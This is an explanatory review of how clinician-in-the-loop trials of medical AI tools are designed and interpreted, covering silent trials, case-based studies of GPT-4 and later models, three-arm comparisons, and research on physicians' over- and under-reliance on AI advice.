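# Clinician-in-the-loop trials of medical AI: how they are designed, what they have found, and why deployment usually comes first

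## What it means to test an AI tool with a clinician in the loop

In a clinician-in-the-loop trial, an artificial intelligence (AI) tool advises or drafts, a clinician makes or approves the decision, and researchers compare the result with care given without the tool. The clinician may be a doctor, a nurse or a clinical officer, who does much of a doctor's work in many African clinics without holding a medical degree. Researchers randomly choose who gets the tool, which is called randomisation, and the people who don't get it form the control group. With enough people in each group, randomisation makes the groups similar in how sick the patients are, how good the doctors are, and everything that nobody recorded. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

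"In the loop" means that a person can still stop or change what the software proposes. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which clinicians validate, refine or override the output at decision points. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) notes that most medical AI is of this kind and concludes that a tool's effectiveness depends partly on how the tool, its users and their workplace interact. The trial therefore tests the clinician and the tool together in a particular workplace, and even an accurate tool can fail it.

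### The tools

Four kinds of tool are common in this field. Image readers mark suspicious areas on an X-ray or scan, or reorder a radiologist's queue so that likely cancers come first. Early-warning scores use a patient's pulse, blood results and other records to estimate the risk of a crisis such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and send an alert when the risk passes a set threshold. Some language models comment on a clinician's entries during a consultation, for example by pointing out a missing test or a doubtful dose. Scribes listen to the conversation and draft the note, which the clinician corrects and signs.

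Image readers and early-warning scores are easier to mark right or wrong than written output, because the patient either had the cancer or did not. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that written output has no single correct version, so clinicians have to check each text against the evidence. The same paper gives the example of a scribe's note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Every sentence in such a note could still be true. Language models can also give a different answer when run again on the same input, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

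### Other ways of testing a tool

Developers and hospitals test these tools in several other ways, and reports often use the word "trial" or "validation" for all of them.

| Kind of study | What clinicians do with the output | Does it affect patients' care? | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Nothing | No | Output on past records or images against the known answer |
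| Silent running | Nothing, because they cannot see it | No | Output on current patients against what later proves true |
| Case-based trial | Use it on written cases | No | Clinicians randomised to work with or without the tool |
| Before-and-after study | Use it in care | Yes | Patients before the tool arrived against patients after |
| Trial of AI acting alone | Take no part in the decision | Yes, in a live trial | The AI's decisions against ordinary care |
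| Live trial with a clinician in the loop | Use it in care, and decide | Yes | Randomised groups treated over the same period |

Retrospective validation is the cheapest of these and usually comes first. Its two basic measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. Accuracy is a poor substitute when a condition is rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of notes, where a model that labels every note negative is 95% accurate but misses every case.

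Testing a tool on old records can also make it look better than it is. If the data for a sepsis model include antibiotics that a doctor had already ordered, the model may "predict" a diagnosis the doctor has already made. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem. Some models look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Their results can be checked only for patients whose doctor thought it worth ordering an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan. The test therefore leaves out the patients nobody suspected of having the disease, whom such a model could help most.

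Silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, deals with part of this. The hospital runs the tool on current patients and hides the output from the people treating them. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such runs in pathology, adds that the system must not change during the run.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this step can matter. A team in Toronto tested a model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On past images its AUC was 0.90. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance.) On 523 kidneys from current patients, the AUC fell to 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney, giving a sensitivity of 100% and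 a specificity of zero. The new patients were younger, but the main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Re-saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUC back to about 0.85, and a retrained version passed 0.90 on a further batch.

Nobody treating those infants saw a prediction, so the exercise could not show whether surgeons would have decided better with one. All silent trials share this limit. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation in the British health service, notes that shadow mode removed the risk of clinicians deferring wrongly to the software. It also meant that the evaluation could not measure how often they would have done so. Of the 75 silent trials covered by *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, the great majority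 reported AUC and similar technical scores, while far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on site established to be true.

A case-based trial puts the AI tool's output in front of clinicians and has a randomised control group. Researchers can run one quickly and grade the answers against a known diagnosis. But it only provides evidence about how clinicians reason through written cases, because somebody has already picked out and typed up the relevant facts, no other patients are waiting, and no patient is treated on the basis of the answers.

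A before-and-after study tests a tool in real care but has no control group. If deaths from sepsis fall in the year after a hospital switches on an alert, the cause may be a mild winter or extra nurses. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, make this point about tracking outcomes in general: without a comparison group, nobody can attribute a change to the tool. They also note that international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and they fear that such a shift would invalidate a randomised trial as well. That seems too strong. A new definition would apply to both randomised groups from the same day, so they could still be compared, even if the result became harder to interpret. In a before-and-after study, the patients in the two periods would have been diagnosed under different definitions.

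Vasey and colleagues add a stage, early live evaluation, between silent running and a full comparative trial. A few clinicians use the tool on real patients while researchers watch for harm, confusion and awkward workflow. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage to the first two phases of drug testing, which look at safety and early signs of benefit before a large phase 3 trial measures the effect.

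The last distinction is whether the clinician or the AI makes the decision. A trial in which software clears normal X-rays without a radiologist looking at them is a trial of AI acting alone. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts 8,532 registered studies along seven dimensions, one of which is the AI's degree of autonomy. Removing the clinician removes a source of delay and disagreement, but also the person who might have caught a mistake, so results for AI acting alone do not carry over to AI used with a clinician, and vice versa.

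### From output to patient

A tool with a clinician in the loop helps a patient only if six conditions hold: the output is correct, the clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it, the action is possible, and the patient does better because of it. Retrospective validation and silent running test the first condition, while a live trial that measures patient outcomes tests all six together.

This idea predates current tools. In *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, Coiera (2019) describes a similar chain for any health information system: a user interacts with it, receives information, changes a decision, alters the care, and the patient's outcome changes. Fewer events reach each successive step, but those that do are usually worth more. Coiera defines the value of information as the difference in expected benefit between deciding with it and proceeding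 without it, so even accurate information has no value if it changes no decision and no outcome.

In a hypothetical hospital, 200 of 10,000 patients develop sepsis. An early-warning score with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 160 of them, along with 490 of the 9,800 patients without sepsis, so about one alert in four is correct. Doctors open 144 of the 160 correct alerts, believe 120, and request an intensive-care bed for 108 of those patients. But the unit is full all winter, so the patients get beds no sooner than they would have without the score. Fifty of the 200 patients with sepsis die, as do 50 of 200 in a control group treated without the score.

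The score was as accurate as its published sensitivity and specificity indicated. But the benefit depends on the product of the links, each measured as the share of cases that get through from the link before, and one link was zero. Losses accumulate even when no link is zero. If there had been a bed for all 108 patients, and earlier transfer had saved one in twelve of them, nine more people would have lived, out of the 160 whom the tool had correctly identified. With six links that each let through 90% of cases, only 53% of cases benefit.

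Coiera gives a real example of such a chain breaking, from a computer system (not an AI one) that sent cardiac rehabilitation teams reports on the quality of their care. Out of 1,000 indicators, 614 gave the teams something to act on. The teams decided to tackle 379 and carried through 31, and no patient outcome changed. Coiera concluded that a better tool would have made no difference because the teams lacked staff and leadership. A British general practitioner interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* anticipated the same problem, saying that a risk score is "another burden" for a practice with no capacity to respond.

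A tool can also fail before its result reaches a clinician. Fosset and colleagues describe a system that detected diabetic eye disease at specialist level on past photographs. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet connections led it to reject images or time out, leaving nurses without a result. When a result does arrive, clinicians sometimes reject good advice (under-reliance). They also sometimes accept bad advice (over-reliance), so the 490 false alarms can do harm.

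A tool can also succeed at every step except the last, which is improving the patient's health. In *The Last Mile*, another paper from 2019, Coiera gives the example of software that reads thyroid scans for cancer as well as specialists do. Doctors already find and treat too many thyroid cancers that would never have caused trouble, so more accurate detection may lead to more treatment without helping patients.

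Some AI tools are worth having even if they don't improve patient outcomes. A scribe that saves a doctor an hour a day is useful as long as patients fare no worse, a standard that trialists call non-inferiority. A sepsis alert does have to improve outcomes, because that is its purpose.

### Reading the result

Trials of these tools often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. If the invented hospital has enough beds, 41 of the 200 septic patients die with the score and 50 of 200 die without it. The odds of death are then 41 to 159 (0.26) with the score and 50 to 150 (0.33) without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.77. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and for a bad event such as death, a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

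An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of risks. The risk of death here fell from 25% to 20.5%, a relative drop of 18%, while the odds fell by 23%. The two ratios are nearly equal when events are rare, but the gap grows as events become more common. If the share of good treatment plans rises from 50% to 60%, the odds ratio is 1.5, although good plans have become only 20% more common.

The nine fewer deaths might also be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. McKinney and colleagues explain that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the invented trial, the interval around 0.77 runs from 0.48 to 1.24. It includes 1, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide if the tool made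 no difference. Here it is about 28%, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 5%. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.67 and 0.90, and the same effect would be significant.

A statistically significant difference is not necessarily important, because, as McKinney and colleagues warn, even a trivial difference will reach significance in a large enough trial. With AI tools, it is at least as tempting to make the opposite mistake and read "no significant difference" as proof that a tool does nothing, even though its effect on patients depends on so many steps that it is often small. The interval from 0.48 to 1.24 is compatible with a tool that halves the odds of death and with one that raises them by nearly a quarter.

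## Comparing the clinician alone, the clinician with AI, and the AI alone

Most trials compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, which shows whether the tool helps. Adding a third arm, in which the AI works through the same cases alone, also shows whether the clinician improves on the AI's answers or makes them worse. With all three arms, a trial can test whether the clinician with AI does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

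Here are some invented results for 100 written cases:

| Who would be right working alone | Cases | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 0 | 25 | 12 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 100 | 70 | 85 | 81 |

The clinician adopts the AI's answer in 12 of the 25 cases where only the AI was right, and keeps their own in nine of the ten where only they were right. With the AI, the clinician scores 81, which is better than the clinician alone (70) but worse than the AI alone (85). A pair that always chose the right answer when either of them had it would score 95.

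A two-arm trial would report only the 70 and the 81, and a much weaker tool could produce the same two numbers. Suppose the AI alone is right in 67 cases, including 12 that the clinicians alone would get wrong. If the clinicians accept all 12 of those answers and switch to the AI's wrong answer in only one of the 15 cases that they alone had right, they again score 81, which is 14 more than the AI alone. The two-arm result would not show whether the hospital should find out why its doctors reject good advice, as with the stronger tool, or make sure that a doctor checks every answer, as with the weaker one.

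The AI-alone arm is a trial arm in a looser sense than the other two, because researchers don't randomise the model. They give it the same cases as the clinicians, and graders mark its answers alongside theirs. The person who writes the model's prompt is usually better at prompting than a busy doctor.

### The two GPT-4 trials

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American doctors at the end of 2023. There were 26 attendings and 24 residents, who were still in training. All could use their usual references, such as Google and the clinical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They had an hour to do as many of six cases as they could. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

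For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders marked every grid without knowing which group the doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, run three times on each case, had a median of 92%. It scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

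The trial did not show that GPT-4 helped, and doctors who had it scored well below GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the confidence interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. It also notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations for the shortfall, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

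The 92% has since been used to argue for taking the doctor out of the loop, but it is too weak to support that. epocrates, a medical reference and news service, cites it as a stark example of collaboration making things worse when the model is the better of the two. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, has run the argument that physicians who oversee AI-assisted care might make it worse for patients. The 92% rests on only 18 answers, three to each of six cases. The grid also gave up to 12 points for the findings for and against the three diagnoses but only 2 for the final diagnosis, so a model could score much higher by writing fuller lists. Goh and colleagues themselves warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

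A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested management, meaning decisions about what to do next, rather than diagnosis. It split 92 doctors evenly, again between GPT-4 plus references and references alone, and used five cases written by experts. An expert panel agreed the marking scheme in advance. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored significantly higher. They also scored about as well as GPT-4 alone, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025), a release from one of the hospitals involved. Graders saw potential for mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 5.3% of those written without it. The rates for potential severe harm were nearly identical.

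The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first trial's confidence interval includes a gain of several points. The tasks also differ. A diagnosis can be simply right, whereas a management plan has many parts. A doctor who has forgotten one can add it after reading a chatbot's answer, without having to change their mind about anything. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, and the extra thought may explain some of their advantage.

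### The NOHARM physician study

By 2026, much stronger models were available. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of medical advice, and the paper's July 2026 version adds a randomised study of 101 physicians working with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the records alone. The researchers chose 100 of 16,399 consultations, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 across the 100 cases, and experts rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could.

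A plan's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of its actions that the experts thought appropriate) and its recall (the share of the appropriate actions that it includes), so it is low if either is low. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones and moderate errors eight times as much, and any plan with a severe error scores zero for that case. Language models marked the plans, and they agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

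The participants were fully trained generalists, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each worked through six cases, two in each of three arms:

- conventional resources, with web search and references but no AI
- AI-assisted, with a chat window to GPT-5.4 and no other AI
- any resource, including whatever chatbot or medical AI product the physician liked

This is a crossover design, in which every physician works in every arm, so a few unusually good doctors cannot skew the comparison as they could in a trial that splits 50 people into two groups. However, a physician may carry an idea from a case done with AI into a later one done without it. Wu and colleagues varied the order of the arms to limit this contamination, and accept that some will remain.

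To compare these arms with the AI alone, the researchers ran the models on the same 100 cases, with nearly the same instructions the physicians received.

Physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the conventional arm, and both differences were statistically significant (adjusted p < 0.05). The paper calls the gains modest. It charts the scores but gives only p-values in the text, although a hospital deciding whether to buy such a tool needs the size of the gain more than its p-value. As in the 2024 trial, physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone.

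Many of the physicians hardly used the AI. The rules allowed it for 404 of the 606 answers, but physicians messaged the study's GPT-5.4 chat in only 222 cases, sending fewer than two messages on average in those cases. When they could use any resource, they used the medical search tool OpenEvidence for 22.3% of answers and general chatbots such as ChatGPT for 19.8%, according to OpenEvidence's own press release (OpenEvidence, 2026).

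When Wu and colleagues regrouped the answers by whether the physician had actually used AI, the gap widened (p < 0.001). This comparison is no longer randomised, so the wider gap may not be the tool's true effect. Physicians who choose to use AI may also take more trouble over their plans. The analysis adjusts for each physician's general skill and each case's difficulty, but it cannot adjust for why a physician asked for help on one case and not another.

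On the third question, the researchers added every recommendation that GPT-5.4 had made in each physician's chat to what that physician had written, and scored the combined plan. It scored higher than both the physician's own plan and the AI's advice as given in the chat. So the physicians had thought of useful things that the AI had missed, and had also left out useful things that it had told them. Both middle rows of the invented table therefore had plenty of cases. The result shows that the pair could do better than either alone, but joining two lists is bound to raise recall, and no physician in the study had to produce the combined plan by sorting the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. Physicians can get that sorting wrong. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, they scored lower when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

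The AI-alone results also give a reason to keep a physician involved. Across 20 prominent language models and four medical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for a plan to do nothing. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), the best score, 86.15%, belonged to the medical publisher's own tool, which still had potential for severe harm in about one case in 35.

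Some studies have no separate control group. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), nine eye doctors wrote a diagnosis and plan for written cases, read the answer from AMIE, a Google medical model, and then revised their own. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes the same procedure with nine primary care physicians and 200 scenarios. This design shows what each doctor changed after seeing the AI's answer. But a second look can improve an answer even without AI, so researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the AI unless they also have a group that revises unaided.

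### The o1-preview comparison

The study behind many headlines about AI beating doctors had no clinician-with-AI arm for the model it tested. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026 by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. It reported five experiments on difficult written cases, with hundreds of physicians as the baseline, and a sixth on patients from a Boston emergency department. The part of the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief describes these patients as "randomly selected", which means they were sampled to be typical of the department's patients, not randomised to be treated with or without the tool.

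In the sixth experiment, the researchers gave o1-preview the unedited records of 76 patients as they stood at several points in the visit. Two attending physicians gave their own diagnoses, and two others judged all the answers without knowing which came from the AI (Fortune, 2026). At triage, when the least information was available, o1-preview diagnosed 67.1% of cases correctly and outperformed the physicians, according to ČT24's Czech television report *AI předčila lidské lékaře, diagnózu v praxi určila mnohem lépe, ukázal výzkum*. Brodeur told Digital Health Insights that the gap closed as more information came in.

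This is good evidence that a model can read a messy record and suggest a plausible diagnosis early. Because it compares the AI alone with the clinician alone, it is much more useful for deciding whether to replace doctors with the model than whether to give them the model to use. Goh and colleagues had already shown that a model can score far higher than doctors on its own yet make little difference when doctors use it. Brodeur makes the same distinction, saying that the next step is to give such models to physicians and test whether they make better decisions than with conventional resources.

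### What written cases can and cannot show

Much of the work of diagnosis is over before a case is written. Goh and colleagues replaced telltale medical terms in their cases with plain descriptions, so that the terms wouldn't give away the answer. For example, *livedo reticularis* became a purple, red, lacy rash. But the doctors in the trial still didn't have to notice the rash or decide that it mattered more than the patient's sore knee. Neither did the model, which depends on other people for noticing more than for any other part of the job.

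Wu and colleagues partly fixed this by starting from real consultations, with their gaps and distractions, but had to alter details to protect patients' identities. They also added missing information where a case would otherwise have been hard to interpret, which they say may have improved the scores of both models and physicians. The emergency records in the o1-preview study were rawer, although a nurse or doctor had still examined the patient and recorded the findings. Doing well on written questions may not carry over to the rest of clinical work. The Decoder reported that physicians judging answers to 98 written primary care queries preferred a Google DeepMind system to GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30, but that the system still trailed experienced physicians overall.

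The choice of cases also affects the measured benefit. Goh and colleagues left out simple cases, and the consultations in the NOHARM study were all questions that a doctor had sent to a specialist. A tool can help more with cases like these than with sore throats and repeat prescriptions, so the average gain on the written cases probably overstates the average gain in a clinic.

The doctors in the 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on a case. The extra two minutes per case in the management trial had no consequences for the participants, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need another 40 minutes. A doctor without that time will either not use the tool or take the time from something else, such as examining the patient. But a rushed doctor also forgets more, so may benefit more from a prompt. A case-based trial cannot show which of these would happen in a clinic.

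No one comes to harm in these studies either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) randomised critical care physicians to see different AI advice on written sepsis cases. It was not registered as a clinical trial, on the grounds that it measured only simulated outcomes. The percentages for severe harm in the NOHARM study are experts' judgements of what an error could lead to, and Wu and colleagues say not to read them as rates of real events. Low stakes may also change behaviour. A physician who sends the chatbot one message about a test case might send five about a real patient they were worried about, or might ignore the chatbot and phone a colleague.

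The scoring worries me-too critics less than it should, because it bears directly on the comparison with the AI alone.

Suppose experts list 15 appropriate actions for a case. A doctor writes down ten actions, nine of them on the list, for a precision of 90%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 72%. A model writes down 16, of which 13 are on the list, for a precision of 81%, a recall of 87% and an F1 of 84%. The model's F1 is much higher even though it made three mistakes and the doctor made one. Some of the six actions the doctor left out may be real oversights, but others may be things any doctor would do without writing them down.

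Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may count an action as omitted when the text only implies it. They deduct marks for very long answers, but the ranking of the models is almost the same without the deduction. This is more reassuring for comparisons between models, which all write at length, than for comparisons between models and people. Eight language models also generated the list of possible actions, which physicians then checked and experts rated, so a physician would get no credit for a sensible step that no model had proposed. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* shows how differently physicians and models write. When physicians typed shorthand such as "no change", the researchers used software, including a language model, to expand it into a full plan before grading.

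These problems affect the AI-alone comparison more than the comparison between clinicians with and without AI. In the latter, clinicians write both sets of answers under the same conditions, although those with a chatbot can still imitate its thoroughness as well as use its ideas.

Trials that use written cases are cheap and fast, and they allow comparisons that a live trial can't make. Goh and colleagues collected all their data in a month and offered participants at most $7,600 in total. Every doctor can assess the same patient, which never happens in a clinic. An AI-alone arm is also easy to add. In a live trial, that arm would leave sick people to the software, and few ethics committees would agree to that for a tool meant to advise a doctor. The trial of a language model in Kenyan clinics could test the tool on real patients, but written cases remain the practical way to find out whether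 a clinician using the tool does better than the tool alone.

They also let researchers test new models quickly, but only in the AI-alone arm. Wu and colleagues ran 45 language models on their cases and can run the next one as soon as it is released. To learn how physicians perform with that model, they would have to recruit another hundred physicians.

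## Whether clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians can over-rely on the tool by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
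| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers measure reliance mainly from cases where the clinician and the tool disagree, because when they agree, the clinician's final answer is the same whether or not they considered the tool's. They therefore calculate two rates. The adoption rate is how often clinicians switch to the tool's answer when they were wrong at first and the tool was right. The resistance rate is how often clinicians keep their own answer when they were right at first and the tool was wrong. A clinician who always copied the tool would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. In the previous section's invented 100 cases, the clinician adopted 12 of 25 good answers and resisted nine of ten bad ones, so under-reliance was the bigger problem.

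An average score hides both rates. Suppose two clinics each try a tool on 200 cases:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 22 | 50 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones | 2 | 30 |
| Right with the tool | 160 | 160 |

Both clinics gain ten percentage points in accuracy. But in clinic B, 30 patients whom an unaided doctor would have diagnosed correctly now get a wrong diagnosis. If most of the 50 corrected errors involved harmless rashes and some of the 30 new errors are missed melanomas, clinic B's patients could be worse off than before. A trial that compares doctors who have the tool with other doctors who don't would find the same gain in both clinics, because no doctor diagnoses the same case with and without the tool.

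### Ways of measuring reliance

The most direct method, as in the AMIE study of eye doctors, is to have each clinician answer a case unaided and then revise the answer after seeing the advice. Researchers can then count every change, for better or worse, but they still need a control group that revises without AI. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, and researchers gave half of them a certified AI tool and the other half ordinary search tools. As Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports, the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools. Without the second group, the AI would have got the credit for an 11-point gain. (It did save time: 94 seconds per case against 206.)

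Answering first may also make clinicians harder to sway than they are at work, where the advice can appear before they have decided. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its explanation first.

Good tools are rarely wrong, so a study may contain few chances to observe over-reliance. Researchers can create more by planting wrong advice, which also lets them randomise who sees it. But they choose the number and kind of errors, so the results can't show how often doctors will meet such errors in practice.

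In live use, software can log whether clinicians follow or override each piece of advice, but not who was right. A high override rate could mean that the advice is bad or that clinicians are rejecting good advice. Somebody has to review the cases to find out, ideally without knowing what the clinician decided, because that could bias their view of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 urgent alerts from a randomised trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, and judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

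An earlier Kenyan study shows how hard such reviews are to interpret. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits to clinics where staff could ask GPT-4o to comment on their notes. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits. Clinicians appeared to adopt it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result. The reviewers also had safety concerns about the clinicians' own initial notes in 547 visits, and judged that the tool had fully or partly removed a risk in only 118 of these visits. Clinicians therefore appeared to adopt most of the bad advice and little of the good, though some of the apparent adoption of bad advice may be coincidence. In 37 cases, the advice was harmful because it left out an important diagnosis.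 A clinician who had missed the same diagnosis would seem to have adopted the omission, even without reading the advice.

Another approach is to look for traces of the AI in what doctors write. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a live trial, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which visits had involved the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt its output. But the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or copied only its rare mistakes.

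### The study of 46 physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the unaided-then-aided method with 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin disease. The tool, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer and cites the passages it is based on. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

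Accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% aided, over 736 paired responses:

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. The physicians adopted 110 of the 171 good answers they needed (an adoption rate of 64.3%) and resisted 31 of the 48 bad ones (a resistance rate of 64.6%). They were clearly not copying blindly, but they responded wrongly to about a third of each.

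Physicians lost more correct answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much. They rejected a correct answer from CORA 61 times when their own was wrong, and gave up a correct answer 17 times when CORA's was wrong. In the other six changes from a right answer to a wrong one, CORA had also given the right answer. The study had no control group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so physicians might have made some of the 110 corrections without its help.

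Physicians were much more likely to follow CORA's answer, right or wrong, when they judged that at least one cited passage supported it. They adopted 76.9% of the correct answers they needed when they saw support, compared with 34% when they saw none. They resisted only eight of 23 wrong answers that seemed to have support, compared with 23 of 25 that didn't.

Trusting a supported answer was reasonable on average. Among the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when most did not. Chanda and colleagues think the danger is passages that discuss the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer, because these look like proof to someone reading quickly.

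The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions, and nobody randomised the citations. A physician who was already wavering may have rated a passage as more supportive because of that doubt. Chanda and colleagues do cite other research in which non-experts said they trusted a model's answers more when it gave citations, even randomly chosen ones. To test the effect of citations on physicians, they propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, only matches the topic or contradicts them, or with no citations.

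### Trials that planted wrong advice

The best randomised evidence on bad language-model advice comes from the trial with planted errors mentioned in the previous section, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

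About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set of recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

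Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points, twice the average loss across all cases. The training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect these doctors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors do worse with an unreliable tool than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

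Wrong advice makes even very experienced radiologists much less accurate, though it affects them less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

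*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberately inserted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals can only help when the other models don't make the same mistake, and those models may detect inserted errors more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself.

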